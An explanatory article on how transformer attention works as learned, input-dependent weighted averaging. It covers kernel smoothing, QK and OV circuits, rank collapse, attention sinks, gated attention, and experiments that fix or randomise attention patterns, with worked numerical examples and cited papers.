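# Attention as learned, input-dependent averaging: how it links distant parts of text and code, and what attention patterns can explain

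## What does an attention layer compute?

Attention is an operation in neural networks that combines information from different positions in a sequence, such as the words of a text or the symbols of a computer program. At each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. It computes the weights from the sequence itself, so a different sentence yields different weights. The transformer, the network design behind most current large language models, repeats attention in each layer, and in a standard transformer only attention carries information between words. If a model completes a sentence with a name that appeared three pages earlier, attention has carried information forward from those pages.

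The weights are also easy to extract and plot. Many people have read such plots as explanations of a model's output, and others have disputed that reading.

### Origin in machine translation

Neural translation systems of 2014 typically consisted of two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update a fixed-size vector after each one. An encoder read the source sentence into a single vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that this vector was a bottleneck, since a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. Their model instead kept one vector for every source word. Before each word of the translation, a small neural network scored every source vector against the decoder's current state. A function called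 softmax turned the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the weighted average of the source vectors helped determine the next word. Training adjusted the scoring network along with the rest of the model and required no labels showing which French word corresponded to which English one.

On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score (a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75. The older design's scores fell steeply on long sentences, while the new model's scores did not fall even at 50 words or more. Attention may not account for the whole gain, because the new encoder also processed the source in both directions, while the old one processed it in only one. The plotted weights looked sensible. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight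 was concentrated on "Area" for "zone", then on "Economic" for "économique", and then on "European" for "européenne".

At this point, attention was still an add-on to recurrent networks. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the recurrence and built a translation model, the transformer, from attention and simple layers that treat each position separately. To their knowledge, it was the first such model to rely entirely on attention. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier results, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. Their transformer had an encoder and a decoder. GPT-type language models keep only the decoder and predict each piece of text from what precedes it.

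### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or pieces of code. The splits can look arbitrary. For example, a tokenizer may treat "Ralph" as one token when a space precedes it, but as "R" plus "alph" at the start of a paragraph. A token's position is its place in the sequence. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. An embedding had 512 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and can have tens of thousands in large models.

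Each position carries a vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream starts as the embedding. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. (Real models also rescale the vectors around each layer, but this does not mix positions.) After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

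Feed-forward layers and attention layers alternate along the stream. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same parameters at every position. An attention layer moves information between positions. To show how much depends on this, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can use only the current token to predict the next one. At best, it reproduces how often each token follows each other token, so it can predict "Obama" after "Barack".

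### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run the same computation in parallel, each with its own trained matrices. For an input of n tokens, the residual stream vectors form the n rows of a table X with D columns, where D is the width of the stream.

The head begins by multiplying X with three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each of which compresses a stream vector from D numbers to a smaller number d:

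Q = X W_Q,  K = X W_K,  V = X W_V

Every position now has a query (its row in Q), a key (its row in K) and a value (its row in V). All three are lists of numbers that differ only in the matrix that produced them. As a mnemonic, the query is usually described as what the position looks for, the key as what other positions can match it on, and the value as what it passes on when another position attends to it. The 2014 translation model used the same source vector as both key and value (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2020, *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*). With separate matrices, a head can match a token on one property and copy a different one. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

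The layer next computes the scores as QKᵀ, a table with n rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of query i and key j, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The score is high when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

The head then divides every score by √d. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, the scores therefore typically fall within about 8 of zero. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a gap of 8 between two of them would give one position about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7. They suspected that without this division, softmax's gradients, which guide training, would be close to zero.

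Softmax itself acts on each row of the table separately. It replaces every score s by e^s and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive numbers with a sum of 1. These are the attention weights, and the full table of them is the attention pattern. Multiplying the pattern by V gives each position its weighted average of value vectors. In one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A last matrix, W_O, expands the d numbers of each average back to D, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

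Training sets some of these quantities once, and the head computes the others afresh for every input:

| Quantity | Size | After training |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | D × d each | fixed |
| W_O | d × D | fixed |
| Queries, keys and values | n × d each | change with the input |
| Attention pattern | n × n | changes with the input |
| Output added to the stream | n × D | changes with the input |

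In the 2017 base model, with D = 512 and d = 64, the four matrices of a head contain 131,072 numbers in total, regardless of the text's length. The attention pattern for a 1,000-token text has a million entries, and the trained model stores none of them. Training changes attention weights only through the matrices that produce them.

### A numerical example

Suppose four positions have the values 10, 0, 5 and −5 and the keys (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The query at the fourth position is (√2, 0). Its dot products with the keys are 2√2, 0, √2 and −√2. Dividing these by √d, which is √2 because each key has two numbers, gives scores of 2, 0, 1 and −1.

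| Position | Value | Score | e^score | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 6.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| 4 | −5 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | −0.16 |
| Total | | | 11.48 | 1.00 | 7.46 |

The output, 7.46, is close to the value at position 1, whose key best matches the query. If the query changes to (0, √2) and the keys and values stay the same, the scores become 0, 2, −1 and 1, the weights become 0.09, 0.64, 0.03 and 0.24, and the output drops to −0.15. A plain mean of the four values would be 2.5 for either query.

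### The causal mask and word order

Language models learn by predicting every next token of a training text at once. Without a restriction, a position could attend to the following token and copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, those positions get zero weight. In the example, the query was at the fourth position and could use all four values. At the second position, the same query would have only the scores 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and an output of 8.81.

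Because the mask prevents earlier positions from depending on later ones, a model that generates text can compute each token's key and value once and store them in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the cache's size as twice the product of the number of texts in progress, their length in tokens, the number of layers, the number of stored heads, the head width and the bytes per number. For one text of 100,000 tokens, a model with 60 layers and 8 stored heads of width 128 needs about 25 gigabytes at two bytes per number. To reduce this memory use, many models let several heads share one set of keys and values while each keeps its own queries.

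Attention needs a separate way to represent word order, because the formula adds up contributions from a set of positions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the keys and values came from the token embeddings alone, swapping two earlier words would leave the output of a single attention layer at the last position unchanged. The output at the full stop would be the same for "dog bites man." and "man bites dog." Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a position encoding to each embedding. The encoding is a vector of sines and cosines of the position number p at many different frequencies, with a pair sin(ωp) and cos(ωp) for each frequency ω. The dot product of two such pairs, for positions k apart, is cos(ωk), which depends only on the distance. A head can thus learn to give more weight to a certain distance, whatever the absolute positions. Vaswani and colleagues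 also tried position vectors learned in training, and the translation scores barely differed (25.7 BLEU with learned vectors, 25.8 with sines and cosines). Many later models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so that distance enters the score directly.

Heads use this information. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a few heads that strongly prefer certain relative positions, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

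### Several heads in one layer

A single head computes one average per position, which mixes together information from different places. Processing a verb may require information about its subject from one place and its tense from another, and a single head has to combine both using one set of weights. Vaswani and colleagues gave this mixing as their reason for running eight heads in parallel, each of width 64, which takes about as much computation as one head of width 512. In their tests on English-to-German translation, one full-width head scored 24.9 BLEU, eight heads scored 25.8, and thirty-two heads of width 16 scored 25.4. The gains are modest and come from one language pair, but they suggest that both the number of heads and the width of each head matter.

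In the original description, an attention layer joins the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the products. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently, and each adds its own term to the residual stream. A researcher can remove one head's term without changing the other heads in that layer, and most experiments with individual heads depend on this.

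The basic operation has remained in use as model architectures have changed. Tan and colleagues compiled 59 records of published model architectures up to September 2026. Of the 58 that disclosed enough to classify, 26 were hybrids, which combine different mechanisms. A hybrid might use full attention in some layers and either a recurrent state or attention to only nearby tokens in others. All eleven high-performing open-weight models in their comparison kept some way of attending to individual earlier tokens. The inventory is a curated selection of publicly documented models, so it doesn't show what closed models do.

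### Ablation and activation patching

An attention pattern records where a head's weights fell on one input. To find out whether the head affected the output, researchers have to interfere with the model. Ablation means switching off a component, or removing part of the input, and measuring how the output changes. Activation patching means running the model on one input while replacing a chosen internal activation with its value from another input. These terms are not settled, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one kind of ablation.

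*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Setting an activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, can spoil the answer whether the activation matters for the English language, for the landmark or for the fact that the sentence states a location. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" keeps the language and sentence form the same and changes only the landmark. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched component carries information about which landmark it is.

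The direction of a patch also matters. Copying an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different answers. If two heads each supply the same information, restoring either one repairs a failing run, but knocking out one changes nothing because the other still supplies it. If the behaviour needs both heads, knocking out either one breaks it, and restoring just one has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar mismatch in an idealised model, where patching a single component can flip a decision even though ablating any single component does not. A head may therefore carry the relevant information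 even if ablating it has no visible effect.

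## In what sense is attention an average?

An attention head computes a weighted average, and statisticians have used averages of this kind to predict unknown quantities since 1964. Attention can be seen as a trained version of their method, and it shares some of that method's limits. The layer around the head then transforms the average and adds it to other vectors, so the layer's output need not resemble an average of its inputs.

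### Kernel smoothing

Suppose a dataset has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with known outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, and the task is to predict the outcome for a new input x. In 1964, Nadaraya and Watson each proposed averaging the known outcomes, with more weight on those whose inputs resemble x:

prediction(x) = Σ K(x, xⱼ) yⱼ / Σ K(x, xⱼ), with both sums running over all j

The kernel K is a nonnegative function that is large for similar inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − xⱼ|² / 2σ²), where |x − xⱼ| is the distance between the two inputs and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Dividing by the sum of the kernel values makes the weights sum to 1.

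In attention, the new input is called the query, the known inputs are the keys and the known outcomes are the values. Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with two records, one with key 2 and value 10 and the other with key 5 and value 20. An exact lookup for the key 4 finds nothing. A Gaussian kernel with 2σ² = 1 gives the records weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the weighted average of their values is about 19.5. This average changes smoothly with the query, which allows gradient-based training.

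The chapter also fits 40 noisy points from a known curve. With σ = 0.1, the prediction fits the noise in individual points, and with σ = 2 it flattens towards a horizontal line. At σ = 0.5 it follows the true curve well except near the two ends, where all the neighbours lie on one side.

### From dot products to distances

Attention compares a query with a key by a dot product, but a dot product can be rewritten in terms of a distance:

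|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2 q·k

Solving for q·k, dividing by √d and exponentiating gives

exp(q·k / √d) = exp(|q|² / 2√d) × exp(|k|² / 2√d) × exp(−|q − k|² / 2√d)

The last factor is a Gaussian kernel with σ² = √d. The first depends only on the query, which is the same for every score in a row of the attention table, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax (*Dive into Deep Learning*, *Attention Scoring Functions*). The remaining factor gives extra weight to positions with long keys. If all the keys have the same length, it cancels too, and the head performs exact Gaussian kernel smoothing. *DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2025) proves a general version of this result.

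The four-position example from the previous section shows the effect of unequal keys. Its query was (√2, 0), its keys were (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its values were 10, 0, 5 and −5.

| Position | Squared distance to query | Gaussian kernel | Weight from kernel alone | Key-length factor | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.886 | 0.50 | 4.11 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 0.120 | 0.07 | 4.11 | 0.09 |
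| 3 | 1.17 | 0.661 | 0.38 | 2.03 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 6.83 | 0.089 | 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.03 |

The kernel alone would give 6.67, while attention gives 7.46, because the key at position 1 is longer than the one at position 3. A long key can even get more weight than a key identical to the query. For the query (1, 0), the key (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 and the key (3, 0) has a dot product of 3.

Real models differ by design in how close they come to the equal-length case. Transformers rescale the residual stream around each layer, and Dive into Deep Learning notes that this keeps the lengths of vectors bounded and often constant. However, the keys can still differ in length because W_K can stretch some directions more than others. Some recent model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also rescale the queries and keys, which brings these models closer to exact smoothing.

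Even with unequal keys, a head can do exact Gaussian smoothing if its inputs contain the right information. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, prove this for inputs expanded to include all products of pairs of their entries. Ilin and colleagues need only one extra number per position, the squared length of its vector, which lets the head subtract the unwanted term from the score. Both proofs concern weights that could be set by hand, and Goel and Bartlett leave open what training would find.

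Ilin and colleagues trained a network with four layers and about 800,000 parameters to estimate probability densities from samples. In its first layer, the average attention pattern closely matched a Gaussian kernel. Of the eight heads, three attended to points at close or middle range, one to distant points, and four to points in particular directions. Density estimation is itself a smoothing task, though, so we can infer little from this result about heads in language models.

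The distances in this derivation also have no fixed meaning. Doubling every key and halving every query leaves all the dot products and attention weights unchanged, but it changes every distance. If the keys instead shrink and the queries grow to match, the key-length factors approach 1, and the same attention weights look like almost pure Gaussian smoothing with a query very far from all the keys. The algebra therefore shows that attention is a kind of kernel smoother, but it doesn't define a unique space in which a trained model's tokens attend to their neighbours.

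### What training adds

In Nadaraya-Watson smoothing, an analyst chooses the kernel, and similarity depends only on where the inputs lie. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, compare this method's formula with attention's and stress that attention learns its measure of similarity from the outcomes it has to predict. In the notation used here, the learned part is W_Q W_Kᵀ.

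An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning shows why a trained distance measure can help. In it, each input has five coordinates, but only the first affects the outcome. An ordinary distance counts all five equally, so two inputs with the same first coordinate can look far apart because of the other four. A trained measure can shrink the irrelevant coordinates and keep the relevant one.

Separate query and key matrices also make similarity asymmetric. Craig and Tibshirani use the sentence "Harvey played with Jonny on the swings before he went home". Here "he" may attend strongly to "Harvey", while "Harvey" attends more to "played". A kernel based on distance would assign the same score in both directions, and it would make every word its own best match, because a word's distance to itself is zero.

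In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of kernel and the asymmetry matter. They trained German-to-English translation models, and language models on Wikipedia text, changing only how attention compares the content of two positions. For each kernel, they compared using separate query and key matrices with using a single shared matrix. They measured the language models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually follow.

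| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard attention) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

The Gaussian kernel did about as well as standard attention, so the extra weight for long keys was not important in these models. One possible reason, based on the rescaling argument above, is that either kernel can closely approximate the other when keys are short and queries are long. Tsai and colleagues attribute the failure of the plain dot product to negative scores, which break the assumption that the weights form an average.

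Sharing one matrix lowered BLEU by at most 0.3 and raised perplexity by at most about the same amount, though with the standard kernel it slightly improved the language model. Asymmetry therefore seems less important than the example of "he" and "Harvey" suggests. The test was incomplete, because the language models' causal mask and position terms still treated the two directions differently. Tsai and colleagues also report only the best of five training runs, chosen on validation data, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

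Attention also learns what to average. A Nadaraya-Watson estimator averages the outcomes as recorded, while an attention head averages the vectors X W_V, where W_V is learned. When Tsai and colleagues removed position encodings from the values but kept them in the scores, the original transformer's perplexity fell from 30.97 to 30.50. Those heads apparently needed position information to compute the weights, but not in the vectors they averaged.

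### From a uniform mean to near-selection

The size of the scores determines how evenly a head spreads its weight. Multiplying all the scores by a number has the same effect as changing a kernel's bandwidth. The scores in the running example were 2, 0, 1 and −1. The last column of the table below gives the effective number of positions, which Dive into Deep Learning defines as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

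| Scores multiplied by | Weights | Output | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.29, 0.24, 0.26, 0.21 | 3.12 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.09, 0.24, 0.03 | 7.46 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 0.99, 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 | 9.97 | 1.01 |

When all the scores are equal, the head takes the plain mean of the four values. When position 1's score is much larger than the others, the head almost copies the value at position 1, but not exactly, because softmax gives every visible position some weight. Large scores don't always single out one position. If a query lies midway between two keys of equal length, those two positions keep equal weights no matter how large the scores become.

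A kernel smoother usually has one bandwidth for the whole dataset, whereas an attention head can have a different one at each position. For keys of equal length, attention is a Gaussian kernel in the directions of the query and the key, with σ² = √d / (|q| |k|). A longer query vector narrows the kernel only at its own position, so the same head can average broadly over a paragraph at one word and put most of its weight on a single token at the next.

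The averaged value stays within the convex hull of the value vectors, whatever the weights. For single numbers, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest, so no query in the example can produce an output above 10 or below −5. For three vectors in a plane, it is the triangle with corners at those vectors. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) traces this property to the denominator, and the property holds for any positive kernel.

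A head's output has to lie in the convex hull of the value vectors, which limits what the head can compute. Suppose that one or more earlier tokens match a query equally well and have the same value v, while everything else gets negligible weight. The average is v whether there is one match or three, so the head can't count them. It could count them if another position had the same score and a value of zero, because the output would then be v/2 for one match and 3v/4 for three.

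### The QK and OV circuits

The convex hull applies to the averaged values before the head multiplies them by W_O. Elhage and colleagues separate a head's choice of positions from what it writes after attending to them. Leaving out the causal mask, one line describes both:

output = A X (W_V W_O), where A = softmax(X (W_Q W_Kᵀ) Xᵀ / √d)

The four matrices appear only in two products. W_Q W_Kᵀ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and W_V W_O is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, so a researcher can study a head through these products without interpreting each vector separately.

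Softmax makes the attention pattern A a nonlinear function of the input, but if A is held fixed, the rest of the head is linear. Doubling the residual stream then doubles the output, which is a sum over earlier positions j of the attention weight on j multiplied by xⱼ W_V W_O. The LessWrong post *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* uses this linearity to write a small model with one attention layer as a sum of paths, one directly from the embeddings to the vocabulary scores and one through each head.

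Holding the pattern fixed helps us work out what a head moved, given where it attended. It doesn't explain why the head attended there, and in a real run, changing the input would usually change the pattern too.

The OV circuit can rotate, shrink, enlarge or reverse the vectors it moves, so a head's output can fall outside the range of the inputs it averages. For example, if a stream has one number per position, 4, 6 and 8, and a head at the third position attends equally to all three, the mean is 6. If the OV circuit multiplies by −1, the head adds −6 to the third position, changing it from 8 to 2. Both −6 and 2 are lower than all three inputs.

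*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a head that works this way in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's probability. Someone who saw only the head's attention pattern could easily conclude that it copies the word.

The sum of all the heads' outputs in a layer need not lie in the convex hull of any single head's values either.

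### Repeated averaging makes positions alike

Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them. Suppose two positions hold 0 and 10, and each gives a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the other. After one round of averaging they hold 2 and 8, and after two rounds 3.2 and 6.8. The gap shrinks by 40% each round, so after ten rounds it is about 0.06.

Attention can shrink the differences between positions faster than averaging with fixed weights, because its weights depend on the vectors it averages. As the positions become more alike, their keys do too, and the weights move closer to a uniform mean. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, proved a bound for networks that consist only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward layers. After each layer, the remaining difference between positions is at most a constant times the cube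 of the previous difference. With a constant of 1, a difference of 0.1 falls to at most 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two. The table of vectors approaches one with identical rows. Such a table has rank 1, so the effect is known as rank collapse. A language model with identical rows could not predict different next tokens at different positions.

Real transformers avoid this mainly through the residual connection, which adds a head's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In the example, adding the averages 2 and 8 to the original 0 and 10 gives 2 and 18. The gap grows from 10 to 16, but shrinks relative to the mean, from 2 to 1.6. Feed-forward layers can counteract this relative shrinkage by amplifying small differences. An OV circuit that reverses the sign of its input can also help, because subtracting an average removes some of what the positions have in common.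 Dong and colleagues also removed the residual connections from trained models, including BERT, and the positions quickly became almost identical.

According to the proof, normalisation, the rescaling of vectors around each layer, does not help prevent collapse. But *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can prevent complete collapse with suitable value matrices, though collapse still happens with others. The paper also found that restricting attention to nearby positions slows collapse. Averaging therefore tends to cause rank collapse, and the rest of the architecture determines how far it goes.

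### Attention sinks

Because the weights must sum to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing. Suppose a head usually attends to earlier mentions of the current name, but the name has not appeared before. If all positions score equally low, the head adds the plain mean of their values, which is probably just noise, to the stream.

The output of attention can be close to zero if nearly all the weight goes to a position whose value is close to zero. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with three keys in which one value is (0, 0). That value adds nothing to the sum, but its weight of 0.24 leaves less for the other two values, which brings the output closer to zero. Trained language models often give a very large share of their attention to such a position, usually the first token. Researchers call it an attention sink.

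Suppose none of the four positions in the running example matches, so they all score 0 and the head returns 2.5. Now add a sink with a score of 4 and a value of zero. The sink receives 93% of the weight, and the output falls to 0.17. It acts as a threshold that a real match has to exceed, so if position 1 becomes a strong match with a score of 8, the output rises to 9.81.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao, Tian and colleagues showed how much models depend on these positions. They ran Llama 2 13B on a long book while keeping only the 1,024 most recent tokens in its cache. Perplexity rose to 5,158 once the first tokens dropped out. When they kept the first four tokens along with the 1,020 most recent, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues argue that softmax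 forces heads to put unneeded weight somewhere, and that the first tokens are convenient because every later position can see them.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation more directly in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters that computed each attention weight with a separate sigmoid function, which maps a score to a number between 0 and 1, without requiring the weights to sum to 1. Sinks did not appear, which is strong evidence that normalisation helps to cause them, at least at that scale.

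In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason, arguing that sinks protect a model from too much mixing, the problem behind rank collapse. A head that attends mainly to a nearly empty position leaves the stream almost unchanged, so information at different positions stays distinct. If they are right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should need stronger sinks. Within the Llama 3.1 family, about 46% of heads had a strong sink in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

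In another test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and traced how far the change spread through the model. The change spread further when they removed the special token that normally starts every text. This fits their account, but a model trained with that token may also behave abnormally without it.

The two explanations are compatible. Xiao and colleagues explain why a head needs somewhere to put its weight, and Barbero and colleagues explain why doing nothing so often is useful.

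Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries of the residual stream at sink positions are often thousands of times larger than typical ones. They argue that these entries work like a constant bias, which draws attention to those positions regardless of what the text is about.

### Gated attention

If sinks exist because heads have no other way to do nothing, giving them another way should shrink the sinks. One method is to add an extra term to the denominator of softmax, so that the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. The extra term is equivalent to the sink in the example above, with a value of exactly zero and no corresponding token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, include a trained term of this kind in every head.

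Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied another method in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. After a head has computed its average, their design multiplies each entry by a gate between 0 and 1. The model computes the gate from the residual stream at the position that receives the result:

gated output = (A V) × sigmoid(X W_G), entry by entry

W_G is an additional trained matrix. The weights in A still sum to 1, but the gates at a position can now shrink a head's output there to almost nothing, even if the attention weights are large. The gated result can therefore lie outside the convex hull of the values.

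The experiments covered about 30 variants, with models of up to 15 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. In the standard model, 46.7% of attention went to the first token on average, and adding gates reduced this to 4.8%. The gated models also predicted text better and trained more stably. Most gates stayed close to zero, so the heads often wrote very little.

These results support the view that sinks mostly serve as an off switch, but they don't show whether the switch is there to avoid writing noise to the stream or to prevent mixing. A closed gate does both, so both accounts predict that sinks should shrink. The gate also places a nonlinear step between W_V and W_O, which would otherwise collapse into a single linear map. Qiu and colleagues credit part of the improvement in prediction to this added flexibility, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that sinks are harmful.

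When Qiu and colleagues placed the gate on the values before averaging, the massive activations mostly disappeared, but the first token still received considerable attention. Massive activations may therefore be a common way for models to build a sink, though a sink can evidently form without them.

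## Must the averaging depend on the input, and must it be learned?

A standard attention head mixes information from different positions, its weights depend on the input, and its query and key matrices are learned. A head can have some of these properties without the others. One that always splits its weight evenly between the current token and the previous one mixes positions, but its weights don't depend on the input. A head with random, untrained query and key matrices still gives different weights for different texts.

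Several groups have removed these properties one at a time. Nearly every task required some mixing of information between positions. The models still performed fairly well with random query and key matrices, and they needed input-dependent weights mainly when the relevant information could be anywhere in the text.

### Replacing computed patterns with average ones

Around 2020, researchers began to build transformers whose mixing did not depend on the input. FNet combined positions with a Fourier transform, the same operation for every text. Synthesizer replaced the comparison of queries and keys with synthetic weights, some of them random. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, review this work and quote the Synthesizer paper's conclusion that learning attention from queries and keys is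 "useful but not that important". They also describe two translation experiments from 2020. Raganato and colleagues gave all but one head in each encoder layer a fixed positional pattern and lost no translation quality. You and colleagues replaced the attention within each sentence with fixed bell-shaped patterns with little loss of quality, but found it harder to do without attention from the translation to the source sentence, because the position of the matching source word varies from sentence to sentence.

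These models had fixed mixing from the start. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) asked how much models trained with ordinary attention rely on it. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, encoder models that read a text in both directions and learn by filling in hidden words. For each head, they averaged the attention patterns over many texts, entry by entry, and used that average for every input. They trained only a small classifier on top and left the model's other parameters unchanged.

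Fixing every head in this way lowered scores on six tasks by 8% on average. When only half the heads were fixed, scores barely changed and sometimes rose. The models with the best original scores lost the most. This suggests that data-dependent weights contributed to their strength, but the comparison covers only six models.

Hassid and colleagues also tested the smaller version of RoBERTa with each position attending only to itself. This removes all mixing between positions, so the comparison separates the benefit of mixing from the benefit of input-dependent weights.

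| Task | Ordinary attention | Fixed average pattern | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Fixed mixing is nearly enough to recognise names. The words next to a name often show what it refers to, and about 90% of the average patterns put much of their weight on the token itself or on nearby tokens. Fixed mixing recovers much less of the gain when the model has to compare two sentences or judge grammar. The score on CoLA, the grammar task, falls by about a third in Hassid and colleagues' results, although they write that no score dropped by more than 20%. The paraphrase task provides little evidence either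 way, because the model scores 0.80 even without mixing.

The models' performance dropped more when they had to fill in hidden words. The logarithm of their perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, so perplexity grew to between 2.7 and 4.5 times its original value if these are natural logarithms. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models had specialised in this task during training and therefore adapted poorly to the change. In support, they point to ELECTRA, an encoder with a different training task, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at filling in words, so its performance had less room to fall. Another possibility is that predicting words requires more data-dependent attention than classifying sentences. Experiments that impose the restriction from the start of training can help separate the two explanations.

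### Random query and key matrices

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small models based on the Llama architecture. In one version, Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values while all other parameters are trained. The attention weights still depend on the input, because the model computes the queries and keys from it.

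Another version, MixiT, has no queries or keys. Each layer mixes positions with random weights that stay the same for every input and throughout training. These weights sum to 1 but can be negative, so the result isn't strictly an average.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Repeated lookup | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Wikitext, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
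| FineWeb-Edu, log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

In the retrieval task, the input lists up to 30 pairs of arbitrary symbols, then repeats the first symbol of one pair, and the model has to produce its partner. Picking one of the listed partners at random would be right about 13% of the time, so MixiT had learned almost nothing about which symbols belong together. The other lookup task chains several lookups. In "adcada", a two-step lookup starts from the final "a". The previous "a" is followed by "d", and the "d" before that is followed by "c", so the answer is "c".

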